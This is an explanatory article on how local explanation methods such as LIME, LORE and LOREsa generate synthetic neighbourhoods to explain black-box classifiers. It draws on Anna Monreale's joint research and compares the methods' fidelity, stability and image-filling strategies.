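# Anna Monreale on how synthetic neighbourhoods are generated for local explanations

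## What a synthetic neighbourhood is and why local explainers need one

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "grant" and "deny". Many classifiers are black boxes. Users can submit a case and see the answer, but they can't see how the classifier reached it, either because the owner keeps the model secret or because its inner workings are unintelligible to people. Local explainers are methods that explain one such answer at a time. To explain why a black box turned down a particular applicant (the instance), a local explainer makes up many similar applicants, runs them through the black box, and fits a simple, readable model to the results. The made-up applicants and the labels they receive form the synthetic neighbourhood. The simple model, usually a linear model or a decision tree, is called the surrogate. The explanation comes from the surrogate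 alone, so a poor choice of made-up applicants can spoil it before the surrogate is fitted.

Anna Monreale, who has studied that choice, is an associate professor of computer science at the University of Pisa. She belongs to the KDD Lab, a data-mining group run jointly by the university and Italy's National Research Council. Her 2011 doctoral dissertation at Pisa was on privacy by design in data mining. All of the work on neighbourhoods is joint, and its claims belong to the teams. *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022), which has seven authors, credits Monreale with conceptualisation, methodology, resources and writing. It credits Riccardo Guidotti with the same roles and several others, including software, validation and formal analysis. Francesca Naretto worked on the software and validation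 and ran experiments.

### Why explain locally, and why with artificial cases

The case for working near one instance depends on how simple the decision boundary is there, meaning the boundary in the data where a classifier's answer changes. In *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), which Monreale co-authored, Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues argue that this boundary can be arbitrarily complex over a whole dataset and still have a high chance of being simple around any given point. They reason that a model with complicated boundaries around every point has probably overfitted, which means it has memorised its training data and will not generalise. The argument is sound, but it excludes only the case where all points have complicated surroundings, so the boundary around the one applicant who wants an explanation may still be complicated.

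Whoever explains a black box often has no real cases from which to build a neighbourhood. In their 2022 paper, Guidotti and colleagues assume nothing about the training data. They assume only that the explainer can query the black box as often as necessary and knows something about the features, such as the range of admissible incomes and perhaps how incomes are distributed. This is enough for a program to generate as many cases close to the instance as it needs, which the black box then labels.

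### LIME, step by step

The best-known local explainer is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). "Model-agnostic" means that LIME works on any classifier, since it uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

For a text or an image, LIME first divides the instance into $k$ parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text and superpixels, which are irregular patches of similar adjacent pixels, in an image. A vector $w \in \{0,1\}^k$ then describes each altered version of the instance, with 1 for each part kept and 0 for each part removed, so the original is all ones. LIME draws many such vectors at random, builds the text or image each one describes, and records the probability that the black box assigns to the class being explained.

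The way neighbours are drawn affects how closely they resemble the original image. In *Investigating Neighborhood Generation Methods for Explanations of Obscure Image Classifiers*, Guidotti, Monreale and Cariaggi describe a uniform draw from $\{0,1\}^k$, which is like tossing a coin to decide whether to keep each part. With 64 patches, this keeps 32 on average, and more than 99 draws in 100 keep between 20 and 44, so hardly any neighbour looks much like the original. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a method in which the number of parts to draw is itself random, so lightly altered versions turn up about as often as heavily altered ones.

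Next come the weights. LIME fits its surrogate $g$ by making this sum small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(w)\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $z$ a neighbour with on/off vector $w$, $f(z)$ the probability from the black box, and $D$ a distance (cosine for texts, Euclidean for images). The width $\sigma$ sets how fast a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The weight is 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$, about 0.02 at $2\sigma$, and about 0.0001 at $3\sigma$. The surrogate is linear, a sum of coefficients for the parts that are present, and a cap on the number of non-zero coefficients keeps it readable. The sign of a coefficient shows whether the part pushed the black box towards the class (positive) or away from it (negative). Most of the running time goes to querying the black box. With 5,000 neighbours, a laptop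 in 2016 took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest, and around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception image network.

Two separate choices define the neighbourhood, the sampler and the width, and neither has an obvious right answer. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes both as heuristic and the width as hard to tune when there are many features. Weighting the samples also doesn't make up for an inefficient sampler. According to *Green LIME* (2025), many samples land so far from the instance being explained that their weight is barely above zero, yet the black box must still label every one.

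### Different data, different neighbours

How LIME generates neighbours depends on the kind of data. For text, it deletes words. For images, it paints over superpixels with one fixed colour, such as grey. For tables, it replaces values with new ones.

According to the comments in the code of *lime tabular*, LIME's module for tables, the program draws each number from a normal distribution and rescales it with the mean and standard deviation of that column in the training data. The draws therefore centre on the average applicant, not on the person whose result is being explained. If that person is unusual, most of the "neighbours" are far away, and only the weights make the explanation local. For categories such as occupation, the code follows the frequencies in the training data, whereas the 2022 paper by Guidotti and colleagues describes LIME as drawing categories uniformly. The difference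 is large for rare values. If there are four possible occupations and one person in a hundred has a particular one, that occupation would fill 1% of the neighbourhood when drawn by frequency and 25% when drawn uniformly.

Guidotti and colleagues began their image study from a difference in how LIME treats data types. In a table, LIME may change a customer's age from 24 to 18 or 36, which adds new information. In an image, it only removes information, so the researchers filled the gaps with pieces of other photographs. LIME also only removes information from texts, so no neighbour contains a word that the original lacked. Some limits of this on/off scheme remain however many neighbours are sampled. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned pictures "retro". The presence or absence of particular patches cannot express the sepia tone, because it runs through the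 whole picture.

### Fidelity and stability

Two measures dominate the comparison of local explainers. Fidelity is the share of cases on which the surrogate $c$ gives the same answer as the black box $b$. For a neighbourhood $Z$,

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{number of } z\in Z \text{ with } c(z)=b(z)}{\text{number of cases in } Z}$$

People want fidelity to measure agreement close to the instance, in what *ABLE* (2025), which proposes another local explainer, calls the "immediate vicinity". However, they usually compute agreement on $Z$, the neighbourhood that the method itself generated. The 2022 paper by Guidotti and colleagues defines fidelity this way, as does the group's earlier *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), where $Z$ is explicitly the set on which the surrogate was trained. Ribeiro and colleagues likewise propose estimating faithfulness on LIME's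 own samples. A low score can result from poor sampling, but also from a surrogate that is too simple or features that do not suit the problem, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's variants.

Stability concerns the explanation itself, and the name covers two properties. One is that similar instances should get similar explanations. The other is that repeated runs on a single instance should agree. Guidotti and colleagues measure the opposite, instability, so low values are good. They write each explanation as a vector $e$ with a 1 for every feature it mentions and a 0 for the rest. For similar instances they compute

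$$\text{instability}(x)=\max_{x_i\in N_5(x)}\frac{\lVert e_i-e\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x\rVert_2}$$

where $N_5(x)$ contains the five nearest other instances in the set under study and $e_i$ is the explanation of $x_i$. The fraction divides the change in the explanation by the change in the instance. Suppose that two applicants lie 0.1 apart, and that the explanation for one mentions age, sex and income while the other omits age. The vectors differ in one place, so their distance is 1 and the ratio is 10 (before the rescaling that the authors apply). Because the formula takes the maximum, a single bad pair fixes the score.

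For repeated runs on one instance the formula is simpler:

$$\text{instability}_{si}(x)=\max_{e_i,e_j\in E_5(x)}\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert_2$$

with $E_5(x)$ the explanations from five runs. There is no denominator, since the instance has not moved, and figures from the two formulas are not comparable with each other. Both share a limitation that follows from the zeros and ones. A rule with the condition "income ≤ 900" and a rule with "income ≤ 700" produce the same vector, so a threshold can wander from run to run without registering as instability at all.

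Explanations can change from run to run because each run generates a new random neighbourhood and fits a new surrogate to it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise because of its weights, but both *Green LIME* and *Regional Explanations* later listed differing results between runs among LIME's known faults. Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable, but the neighbourhood is still just as arbitrary.

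### An illustration: the loan threshold

This invented case uses numbers from an example in the 2022 paper, where age and sex also affect the decision. A black box denies a loan to everyone with an income of 900 or less and grants it to everyone else. The applicant earns 800.

Suppose an explainer draws its neighbours from incomes between 750 and 850, and the black box denies them all. The best surrogate is then a decision tree with no branches that always predicts "deny". Its fidelity is 100% because it agrees with the black box on every neighbour, but the applicant does not learn from it that income mattered, or that earning a little over 100 more would have been enough to be approved.

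If the neighbours instead range evenly from 500 to 1,500, the black box denies 40% of them and grants 60%. A tree with a single branch then recovers the true reason, a threshold at about 900. The same "deny everyone" surrogate agrees with the black box on only 40% of these neighbours, because the test cases have changed.

A linear surrogate fitted without weights to the same wide neighbourhood, with deny coded as 0 and grant as 1, crosses 0.5 at an income of about 931. It wrongly denies the neighbours between 900 and 931, so its fidelity is about 97%. Ranking the two explainers by fidelity on their own neighbours would therefore favour the one with the empty explanation over the one that shows that income matters.

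Measuring stability would not expose the mistake. Five runs of the narrow explainer give five identical empty explanations, and applicants who earn 790 or 810 get the same one, so both formulas return zero. Guidotti and colleagues consider whether low instability might come from a surrogate that has learnt too little, but argue that local methods, being local and partly random, tend not to give the same explanation for different instances. That seems right for most neighbourhoods, but not for one in which every case has the same label. Their generator, a genetic algorithm, avoids the problem by producing one set of neighbours with the instance's label and another set with a different label.

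Balance helps because fidelity tells us little when only a few cases fall on the far side of the threshold. With incomes from 790 to 910, a rule that denies everyone still scores 92%. But very wide neighbourhoods cause a different problem. In the fuller example of the 2022 paper, a man of 25 or under needs an income above 900, while an applicant over 25 without a car needs more than 1,500. A neighbourhood with applicants of all ages would include both thresholds, and a simple surrogate might merge them into one that applies to nobody.

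The same circularity appears in experiments on real images. In *POMELO*, Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026) explained a network that recognises hair colour in portraits, using neighbours made in several ways, including black patches, grey patches and blurring. They tested each explanation by deleting pixels in order of their supposed importance and recording how the network's confidence changed. The deleted pixels had to be filled in, and each way of making neighbours scored best when the test used the same fill. Ademi and colleagues declined to draw firm conclusions from those scores. A fidelity of 99% on a method's own neighbours shows that the surrogate fits the cases the method generated. A fair comparison of two generators needs test cases that neither produced.

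## Rule explanations for tabular data: genetic against random neighbours

LIME generates neighbours for tabular data without considering how the black box will label them. If 95 of every 100 neighbours get the same label as the instance, the surrogate has only five from which to learn what would change the decision. LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which Guidotti, Monreale and four colleagues introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, queries the black box while generating neighbours and uses its predictions to decide which candidates to keep.

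### How LORE evolves a neighbourhood

LORE uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates, recombines and alters them at random, and favours the ones that score best. The population starts as identical copies of the instance. In each generation, crossover swaps the values of two features between pairs of candidates, and mutation replaces some values with random ones that follow the feature's distribution in real data. In *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the 2019 journal version, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues illustrate both steps with loan applicants. Crossing a 25-year-old clerk who earns 800 with a 30-year-old employer who earns 2,000 can produce a 25-year-old employer who earns 2,000. Mutation can change the clerk's age to 27 and income to 1,000. Crossing identical copies changes nothing, so at the start all the variety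 comes from mutation. The search stops after ten generations.

The program runs this search twice, each time with a different score to maximise:

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z)=I_{b(z)=b(x)}+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I_{z=x}$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z)=I_{b(z)\neq b(x)}+\bigl(1-d(x,z)\bigr)-I_{z=x}$$

Here $x$ is the instance, $z$ a candidate and $b$ the black box, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in its subscript holds and 0 otherwise. One search therefore looks for close cases with the instance's label, and the other for close cases with a different label. The last term penalises exact copies. The distance $d$ combines both types of feature:

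$$d(x,z)=\frac{h}{m}\,\text{SM}(x,z)+\frac{m-h}{m}\,\text{NE}(x,z)$$

where $h$ of the $m$ features are categorical, SM is the share of those that differ, and NE is a normalised Euclidean distance over the numeric features.

A candidate with four features, two of them categorical and unchanged, and a numeric distance of 0.1 has $d = \tfrac{2}{4}\cdot 0+\tfrac{2}{4}\cdot 0.1 = 0.05$. In the same-label search it scores 1.95 if the black box keeps the label and 0.95 if the label flips. In the other-label search these scores are reversed. Having the label the search wants adds 1 to the score, as much as the largest possible distance can subtract, so distance only decides between candidates with the same label. Neither score rewards variety, so a long search would tend to crowd the same-label neighbours around the instance and the other-label neighbours just across the nearest stretch of the decision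 boundary.

LORE pools the two sets, about 1,000 cases, and fits a decision tree to them. The path the instance follows down the tree becomes a rule. The paths that lead to another label with the fewest changes become counterfactual rules, which show the person what would have changed the outcome. For a defendant in *compas*, a dataset of over 10,000 people with scores for their risk of reoffending, the rule might be that an African-American recidivist aged 39 or under is high-risk. The counterfactuals might be an age over 40 or a different race.

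### The 2018 comparison with simpler generators

The 2018 paper compares the genetic neighbours with four alternatives, on *compas*, on *adult* (census records, with income above $50,000 as the label) and on *german* (1,000 credit applicants). One alternative takes the 100 real cases closest to the instance, and another adds randomly generated cases to those. The remaining two start from this mixture and either thin it out (instance selection) or duplicate cases with the rarer label until the labels balance (oversampling). These are averages over three types of black box:

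| Neighbourhood | Agreement on the instance | Fidelity (F1) | Agreement on the counterfactual case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | .962 | .993 | .588 |
| 100 closest real cases | .924 | .855 | .349 |
| Real and random cases | .946 | .904 | .494 |
| Instance selection | .916 | .869 | .501 |
| Oversampling | .968 | .965 | .491 |

LORE's fidelity is 9 points higher than the random mixture's, but oversampling closes about two thirds of that gap just by repeating cases. So much of the benefit seems to come from balanced labels, which don't require a genetic algorithm. Agreement on the instance is the only measure that gives every tree the same test. Oversampling scores slightly higher than LORE on it, and the random mixture is less than two points behind.

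LORE's clearest advantage is in the last column, where the test is a new case built from the tree's counterfactual rule. Even so, the black box and LORE's tree gave different labels for about 41% of these cases. Because the labels were binary, the change in the rule would not have altered the black box's decision in those cases.

### Five neighbourhoods, one tree

LORE's rules also varied between runs. The 2018 paper measured this as the overlap between the features used in ten rules for the same instance, where 1 means identical sets. For neural networks and support vector machines (SVMs), the overlap averaged between .69 and .87, depending on the dataset. For Anchor, a rule-based method from the creators of LIME, it averaged between .32 and .79. In *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, Bobek and Nalepa (2023) show the same kind of variation across five runs of existing rule explainers on one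 instance.

The successor by Guidotti and colleagues, LOREsa ("stable and actionable"), appeared online in 2022 and in a journal issue in 2024. Decision trees can change a lot when their training data change a little, while averages vary less. LOREsa therefore generates five neighbourhoods of 1,000 cases, fits a tree to each, and merges the five trees into one. Merging overlays the regions into which the trees divide the data, keeps the label that the trees jointly assign to each region, and removes splits that make no difference. If the merged tree gets the instance itself wrong, which happened in 0.4% of cases, the program starts again. "Actionable" means that users can exclude changes nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

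LOREsa also has a new fitness function. It compares the probabilities that the black box gives to each class, where LORE compared only labels, and lower scores are now better:

$$\text{fitness}_{=}(z)=d(x,z)+l\bigl(b_p(x),b_p(z)\bigr)$$

$$\text{fitness}_{\neq}(z)=d(x,z)+1-l\bigl(b_p(x),b_p(z)\bigr)$$

Exact copies score infinity, and lower scores are better. The vector $b_p$ holds the class probabilities, and $l$ is the cosine distance between two of these vectors. Suppose the black box gives the applicant a "deny" probability of 0.9. A candidate at distance 0.4 with a "deny" probability of 0.45 would get the loan, and scores about 1.11 in the other-label search. A near-copy at distance 0.01, still denied with probability 0.9, gets a better score of 1.01. The published formula therefore does not guarantee that the other-label search returns cases with another label, especially when the boundary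 is far away. The 2018 formula would have ranked these two candidates in the opposite order.

### Replacing the genetic algorithm with random draws

Guidotti and colleagues tested the generator by building a version of LOREsa with purely random neighbours. In the table below, each dataset row gives an average over black boxes, and each remaining row gives an average over datasets.

| | Fidelity, genetic | Fidelity, random | Instability, genetic | Instability, random |
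|---|---|---|---|---|
| *adult* | .99 | .87 | .35 | .40 |
| *compas* | .99 | .93 | .19 | .19 |
| *german* | 1.00 | .89 | .80 | 1.26 |
| Deep neural network | .99 | .85 | .12 | .12 |
| Neural network | .99 | .88 | .84 | .85 |
| Random forest | .97 | .76 | .76 | .79 |

Fidelity is 6 to 21 points higher with genetic neighbours than with random ones in every comparison. Instability falls by more than a third on *german*, by an eighth on *adult*, by 4% for random forests, and hardly at all elsewhere. Results vary widely between instances. On *adult*, the two methods differ by 0.05, with standard deviations of 1.03 and 0.42.

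The fidelity gain is hard to interpret because each version's fidelity is again measured on its own neighbours. On *german*, where the genetic version had perfect fidelity, its rules applied to 87% of the neighbours on average and were right about practically all of them. So at least 87% of the neighbours must have had the instance's own label, although the method aims for balance. The rules had 0.98 conditions on average, so some had none. Those applicants got an empty explanation, like the one in the loan illustration, from a surrogate with 100% fidelity. One possible cause is that the black box gives nearly everyone the same label, which leaves the genetic search few cases with the other label to find.

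The comparison also depends on how the random generator samples. In the code of lore_sa, the KDD Lab's software library, the random generator uses the instance only to determine each feature's type. It then draws new values from the feature's whole range and balances the result. If the ablation used such a generator, it compared nearby cases with cases from anywhere in the feature space, and a simple sampler that stayed close to the instance might have closed part of the gap.

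*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) tests local explainers on 50,000 fresh synthetic cases within a set radius of the instance, rather than on the neighbours they generate. Guidotti and colleagues ran one test that doesn't use neighbourhoods. They built 1,400 synthetic datasets, trained classifiers whose logic they knew, and checked whether each explainer named the right features. LOREsa did best with up to 16 features. With more, it matched LIME and SHAP on rule-based classifiers and did slightly worse than them on linear ones. (SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a method from game theory.) These results support LOREsa as a whole but don't show how much the generator contributed, because the random version was not among the competitors.

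### Where the stability came from

The main comparison in the 2022 paper covers ten tabular datasets and four types of black box. It includes a variant of LOREsa that skips the merging. In this variant, each of the five trees relabels its own neighbourhood, and a single new tree learns from all five relabelled neighbourhoods.

| Method | Fidelity | Instability, similar instances | Instability, same instance |
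|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | .996 | .123 | .259 |
| LOREsa | .992 | .073 | .107 |
| LOREsa without merging | .999 | .083 | .107 |
| LIME | .904 | .787 | .159 |
| SHAP | – | .608 | .017 |

LORE used genetic neighbours, but its explanations varied more between runs than LIME's, so evolving the neighbours evidently does not make an explanation repeatable. LOREsa's instability was 41% lower than LORE's between similar instances and 59% lower between runs, with about the same fidelity. These percentages are safer to compare with the ablation than the raw figures, which can't be on the same scale, since LOREsa averages .073 here but .35 on *adult* and .80 on *german* in the ablation. The ablation did not measure instability between runs.

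The variant without merging only partly supports the conclusion that the generator accounts for fidelity and that repetition and merging account for stability. Guidotti and colleagues say that this variant shows the importance of merging, but merging contributed only .010 of the .050 improvement between similar instances and none of the improvement between runs. Most of the gain in stability came from something both versions share, which could be the repeated neighbourhoods, the new fitness function, or the larger number of cases (5,000, where LORE normally uses 1,000).

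There is some evidence that repetition helps. When the authors varied the number of neighbourhoods, instability reached a low point at five, which they made the default. They also varied the size of each neighbourhood but did not record instability, so they can't rule out that one large neighbourhood would do as well. Sample size does affect fidelity in LIME. *ExpProof* (2025), on explanations for confidential models, found higher fidelity in every case when the number of neighbours rose from 300 to 5,000. The generator may also affect stability, at least on the *german* dataset, where replacing it changed instability by almost the same proportion as the whole move from LORE to LOREsa.

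Merging had a larger effect on the rules. LOREsa's rules applied to 74% of neighbours and classified 77% of those correctly, while LORE's applied to 49% and classified 99% of those correctly. The 77% is hard to reconcile with the ablation, where the same method scores between 96% and 100%. If the 77% is right, merging makes the rules broader but considerably less accurate, and adds little stability.

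The authors attribute SHAP's very low figure of .017 to their use of a single typical case as its point of reference, which left little that could vary between runs. Another reference case could have produced different explanations.

### Cost and the independence assumption

LOREsa took about 316 seconds per explanation on average over all datasets and black boxes, and about 285 without merging. It was much faster in a separate timing with SVMs, taking 8 seconds on *compas* and *german* and 62 on *adult*, while LIME took between 0.2 and 3.1. The genetic algorithm used more than 90% of the time. With 500 candidates, 20 generations, and two searches for each of five neighbourhoods, one explanation may require up to 100,000 queries to the black box. The ten searches are independent, so they could run in parallel, but that would not reduce the number of queries. The method would be impractical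 if the black box's owner charged for each query or limited them.

The generator also treats features as independent. When a mutation changes an applicant's age, it draws the new value from the distribution of ages, regardless of the applicant's education. The authors acknowledge this and suggest adding knowledge about dependencies between features. LIME usually makes the same assumption, which *Regional Explanations* names as a possible source of inconsistent explanations.

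Bobek and Nalepa found that LORE's trees contained "phantom branches", which are based only on generated cases and cover no real ones. A counterfactual rule from such a branch may recommend a combination of features that nobody has. Their method relies mainly on clusters of real data near the decision boundary and generates few artificial cases. It therefore needs real data, whereas LORE was designed not to assume that such data would be available.

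### Sampling and stability in recent work on LIME

More recent explainers also place neighbours on both sides of the boundary. *ABLE* adds a little noise to the instance, pushes each noisy copy across the boundary with an adversarial attack (a search for the smallest change that flips the label), and then pushes it back with a second attack. It fits a linear surrogate to the resulting pairs. Over six datasets and three types of neural network, its four variants averaged between .83 and .91 on $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces, while LIME averaged .50. Stability improved much less. After slight noise was added to the instance, the overlap between the five most important features was .90 to .93 for *ABLE* and .88 for LIME.

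The results resemble those of the LOREsa ablation and have a similar weakness, because the test cases for LIME came from LIME's own sampler. Three of the four variants also need access to the model's internals. The fourth, which only queries the model, had the lowest average on both measures.

The surrogate can matter as much as the sampling. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) kept LIME's random sampling and changed only the surrogate. On Californian house prices, $R^2$ rose from .30 with a linear model to .89 with an ordinary decision tree and .96 with a neural decision tree, whose splits are gradual. On a diabetes dataset, $R^2$ was higher with the linear model (.89) than with the ordinary tree (.56). Since LORE fits trees and LIME fits linear models, part of the difference in fidelity between them may come from the surrogate rather than the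 neighbours.

The linear model on the house prices had a stability of .999 despite its poor fit. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that such near-perfect stability is often a by-product of an inflexible surrogate. This is further evidence against Guidotti and colleagues' view that local methods escape this problem.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured how much LIME varies when only the random seed changes. The black box was a random forest trained on *adult*, and LIME used 5,000 neighbours for each of 120 people. Feature rankings from two runs had a median correlation of .944, compared with .997 for a sampling version of SHAP. The top three features usually stayed the same, so the noise mostly affected the size of the coefficients and the order of the lower-ranked features.

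Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three broad bands before passing it to the forest. LIME's coefficient for age changed by about three times its normal variation between runs, while the surrogate's median $R^2$ went only from .545 to .544. Someone who monitored only the fit would have missed the change in the explanation.

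## The 2019 image study: plain patches against pieces of other images

Guidotti and colleagues objected that LIME only removes information from images and never changes it. In their 2019 image study, they built versions of LIME that fill the gaps with pieces of other photographs, to see whether this would improve the explanations. The new versions mostly produced slightly worse explanations.

The study's third author, Leonardo Cariaggi, had worked on the subject in a master's thesis, *Model-agnostic explanations of black box classifiers for image recognition* (2018), which Monreale and Guidotti supervised. Under the username leqo-c, Cariaggi published a repository of the same title with the code, the test images and the reference areas, so other researchers can repeat the comparison.

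### Four ways to fill a square

LIME normally divides an image into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift. Superpixels are awkward to swap between photographs, so all four variants use a square grid instead. LIME# makes no other change, so it still fills removed cells with a plain colour. R-LIME# fills a removed cell with the matching cell of a randomly chosen image. C-LIME# does the same but uses only images similar to the one it is explaining. H-LIME# chooses each time, with equal probability, between a similar image and one from the rest of the collection.

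The program counts two images as similar when their colours are arranged alike, whatever they show. It shrinks every image to one pixel per grid cell, which makes 64 pixels for an 8×8 grid, and sorts the results into 20 groups with K-Means, a standard clustering algorithm. A white wolf on snow could therefore share a group with a pale clock on a pale wall. But the groups sometimes reflect content too. When C-LIME# explained a picture of a tricycle, the neighbours included wheels from other vehicles.

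### How the study scored an explanation

The test set was 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with 50 from each of 20 classes. Many of the classes look alike, such as timber wolf, white wolf, red wolf, coyote and dingo. The black box was Google's Inception v3. In each photograph, the researchers cut out by hand the part that showed the object named in the network's label, and this part was the reference area.

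An explanation consisted of the $n$ patches with the highest weights. Its precision $P$ is the share of those patches that lie entirely inside the reference area. Its recall $R$ is the share of the reference area's pixels that they cover. The F-measure combines the two, and the authors set $\beta=0.5$ so that precision counts for more:

$$F=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2P+R}$$

To get a sense of the scale, suppose a square object fills the middle third of a 300×300 image. It contains 16 whole cells of an 8×8 grid, and every cell that crosses its edge counts as a miss. The best possible explanation with 15 patches has a precision of 1 and a recall of .70. With 30 patches, precision can't exceed .53, because there are only 16 cells to find. Picking cells at random would give an average precision of .25. The study didn't publish a random baseline, so a rough figure like this has to replace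 it.

These are the average scores for 15 patches, with the 8×8 grid for the four variants:

| Method | Patches | Fill | Precision | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | irregular | plain colour | .437 | .398 |
| LIME# | square | plain colour | .469 | .411 |
| R-LIME# | square | any image | .443 | .386 |
| C-LIME# | square | similar image | .440 | .383 |
| H-LIME# | square | even mix | .478 | .399 |

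### Segmentation and replacement

LIME and LIME# both fill patches with a plain colour, and their patches are almost the same size (LIME's superpixels average 1,405 pixels and the grid cells about 1,406), so the difference between them comes from how they cut up the image. Comparing LIME# with the other three square-grid methods shows the effect of the fill. Random pieces lower precision by .026 and similar pieces by .029, while the mixture raises it by .009. All three lower the F-measure. Plain colour had the best F-measure at every explanation size in the published table, from 10 to 30 patches, contrary to what the objection to LIME would suggest.

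H-LIME# had the best precision with 15 or more patches. According to the paper's text, it also led with 10, but in the table LIME# is higher there, at .521 against .495.

The two measures disagree about LIME# and H-LIME# because of object size. All cells in a grid have the same area, so for any one image recall is a fixed multiple of precision, and the F-measure is too:

$$F=\frac{1.25\,c}{0.25+c}\,P,\qquad c=\frac{n\times\text{area of one cell}}{\text{area of the object}}$$

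With 15 patches, the multiplier is 1.13 for an object that fills 10% of the image and 0.67 for one that fills 80%. On any single image, the two measures would rank the square-grid methods in the same order. The averages differ only because the F-measure gives more weight to images with small objects, so H-LIME# must have done better than LIME# mainly on large objects and worse on small ones.

Guidotti and colleagues attribute the poor result for similar pieces to how little they change the prediction. If C-LIME# replaces white fur with more white fur, the network still predicts "white wolf", and the surrogate assigns the fur no importance. Any method that fills gaps with plausible content runs this risk, but it doesn't explain all the results in the table. Similar pieces were barely worse than random ones at 15 patches, and slightly better at 20 and 25. H-LIME# draws more similar pieces than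 R-LIME# and fewer than C-LIME#, so by this reasoning it should have scored somewhere between them, but it beat both.

These differences are small. Out of 15 patches, about 7.0 fell inside the object with LIME#, 6.6 with R-LIME# and 7.2 with H-LIME#. Precision varied far more from image to image, with standard deviations near .24. Averaging over 1,000 images reduces the uncertainty of each mean to about .008, so LIME#'s lead over R-LIME#'s random pieces is probably real, while H-LIME#'s lead over LIME# could easily be chance. A test on the image-by-image differences would settle it, but none was published.

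They also call H-LIME# the most stable method, meaning that its scores had the smallest spread across images (.239, against .243 for LIME#). They didn't report whether repeated runs on the same image agreed, so the study doesn't show how the fill affects stability in that sense.

### When the network looks elsewhere

Precision and recall compare an explanation with a person's idea of where the object is, but the network may rely on something else. If Inception v3 recognised wolves by the snow, an accurate explanation would highlight the snow and score zero on both.

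Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*. They used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned pages into types such as invoices and budgets. Many pages in their dataset carry identification codes that reveal the type, and earlier research had found that networks rely on them. With patches drawn around blocks of text, LIME ranked the code as the most important region on 15 of 60 pages. With ordinary superpixels from the SLIC algorithm, the code reached the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Someone asked to mark what makes a page an invoice would be unlikely to mark the code, so the 2019 scoring would have counted the more revealing explanation as a mistake.

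Telnoff and colleagues kept the fill black throughout and varied only the segmentation, so their experiment is a larger version of the comparison between LIME and LIME#. The rank correlation between repeated runs averaged .43 with quickshift, .79 with SLIC, .93 with text blocks and .98 with a plain 4×4 grid. Much of this difference comes from the number of patches, since a surrogate with 16 coefficients is easier to estimate consistently than one with hundreds. When they added increasingly fine grids to the text blocks, agreement fell from .84 to .62.

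Explanations of photographs also seem sensitive to segmentation. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks, always with a plain fill. Explanation quality depended a good deal on how the explainer divided the image and whether it spread the weights smoothly over pixels, but little on how it calculated those weights from the network's outputs.

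Finer grids need more samples, which may partly explain why precision in the 2019 study levelled off at about .25 on a 16×16 grid and .1 on a 32×32 grid, which has 1,024 coefficients to estimate. But in the invented example above, random choice on a 32×32 grid would score about .3, and noise alone shouldn't push a method so far below chance. Guidotti and colleagues attribute the decline to small cells missing meaningful patterns, but that doesn't explain such a low score either.

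### Inpainting

Pasting a piece of another photograph into an image produces a collage that doesn't look like a real photograph, even though its pixels are real. An inpainter, a network trained to complete damaged pictures, is meant to avoid this by generating content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added an inpainter called DeepFill to LIME and named the result LIME-G.

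They found that grey patches push a network towards particular wrong answers. Across 200 images with 500 neighbours each, the network gave about a fifth of LIME's neighbours one of three labels: jigsaw puzzle, maze, or hen-of-the-woods (a mushroom). The labels for inpainted neighbours were spread almost evenly. If the network labels most neighbours "jigsaw puzzle", the probability of "dog" is close to zero whichever patches are missing, so the surrogate has little to learn from.

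Agarwal and Nguyen also filled in the area covered by the bird in each of 1,000 bird photographs and classified the results with Inception v3. The network had identified the correct species in 92.3% of the originals. It still did so in 26.4% of the pictures with a blurred bird and 13.3% of those with a grey one, because the outline remained visible. Accuracy fell to 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise, so a fill doesn't have to be realistic to remove evidence.

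LIME-G's explanations were modestly better than LIME's. On ImageNet, boxes drawn from LIME-G's heat maps missed the object in 26.6% of images, compared with 28.1% for LIME. In a pixel-deletion test like the one that Ademi and colleagues later used, LIME-G scored .117 and LIME .136 (lower is better). The test's blank fill is more like LIME's grey than an inpainter's output, so a similarity between LIME-G's fill and the test's can't explain its better score. On a third measure the two were about equal. LIME-G's heat maps also varied less between random seeds, especially with 150 superpixels, although LIME's varied less on birds and medium-sized objects.

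### Better inpainters, less repeatable explanations

Newer work has reversed part of that result. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) replaced DeepFill with a newer inpainter, LaMa, and called their method LILI. They measured realism as the distance between the features a network extracts from altered and original images, so a lower score means a closer match. LILI scored 6.7, LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5. By this measure, the older inpainter produced less realistic neighbours than plain colour did.

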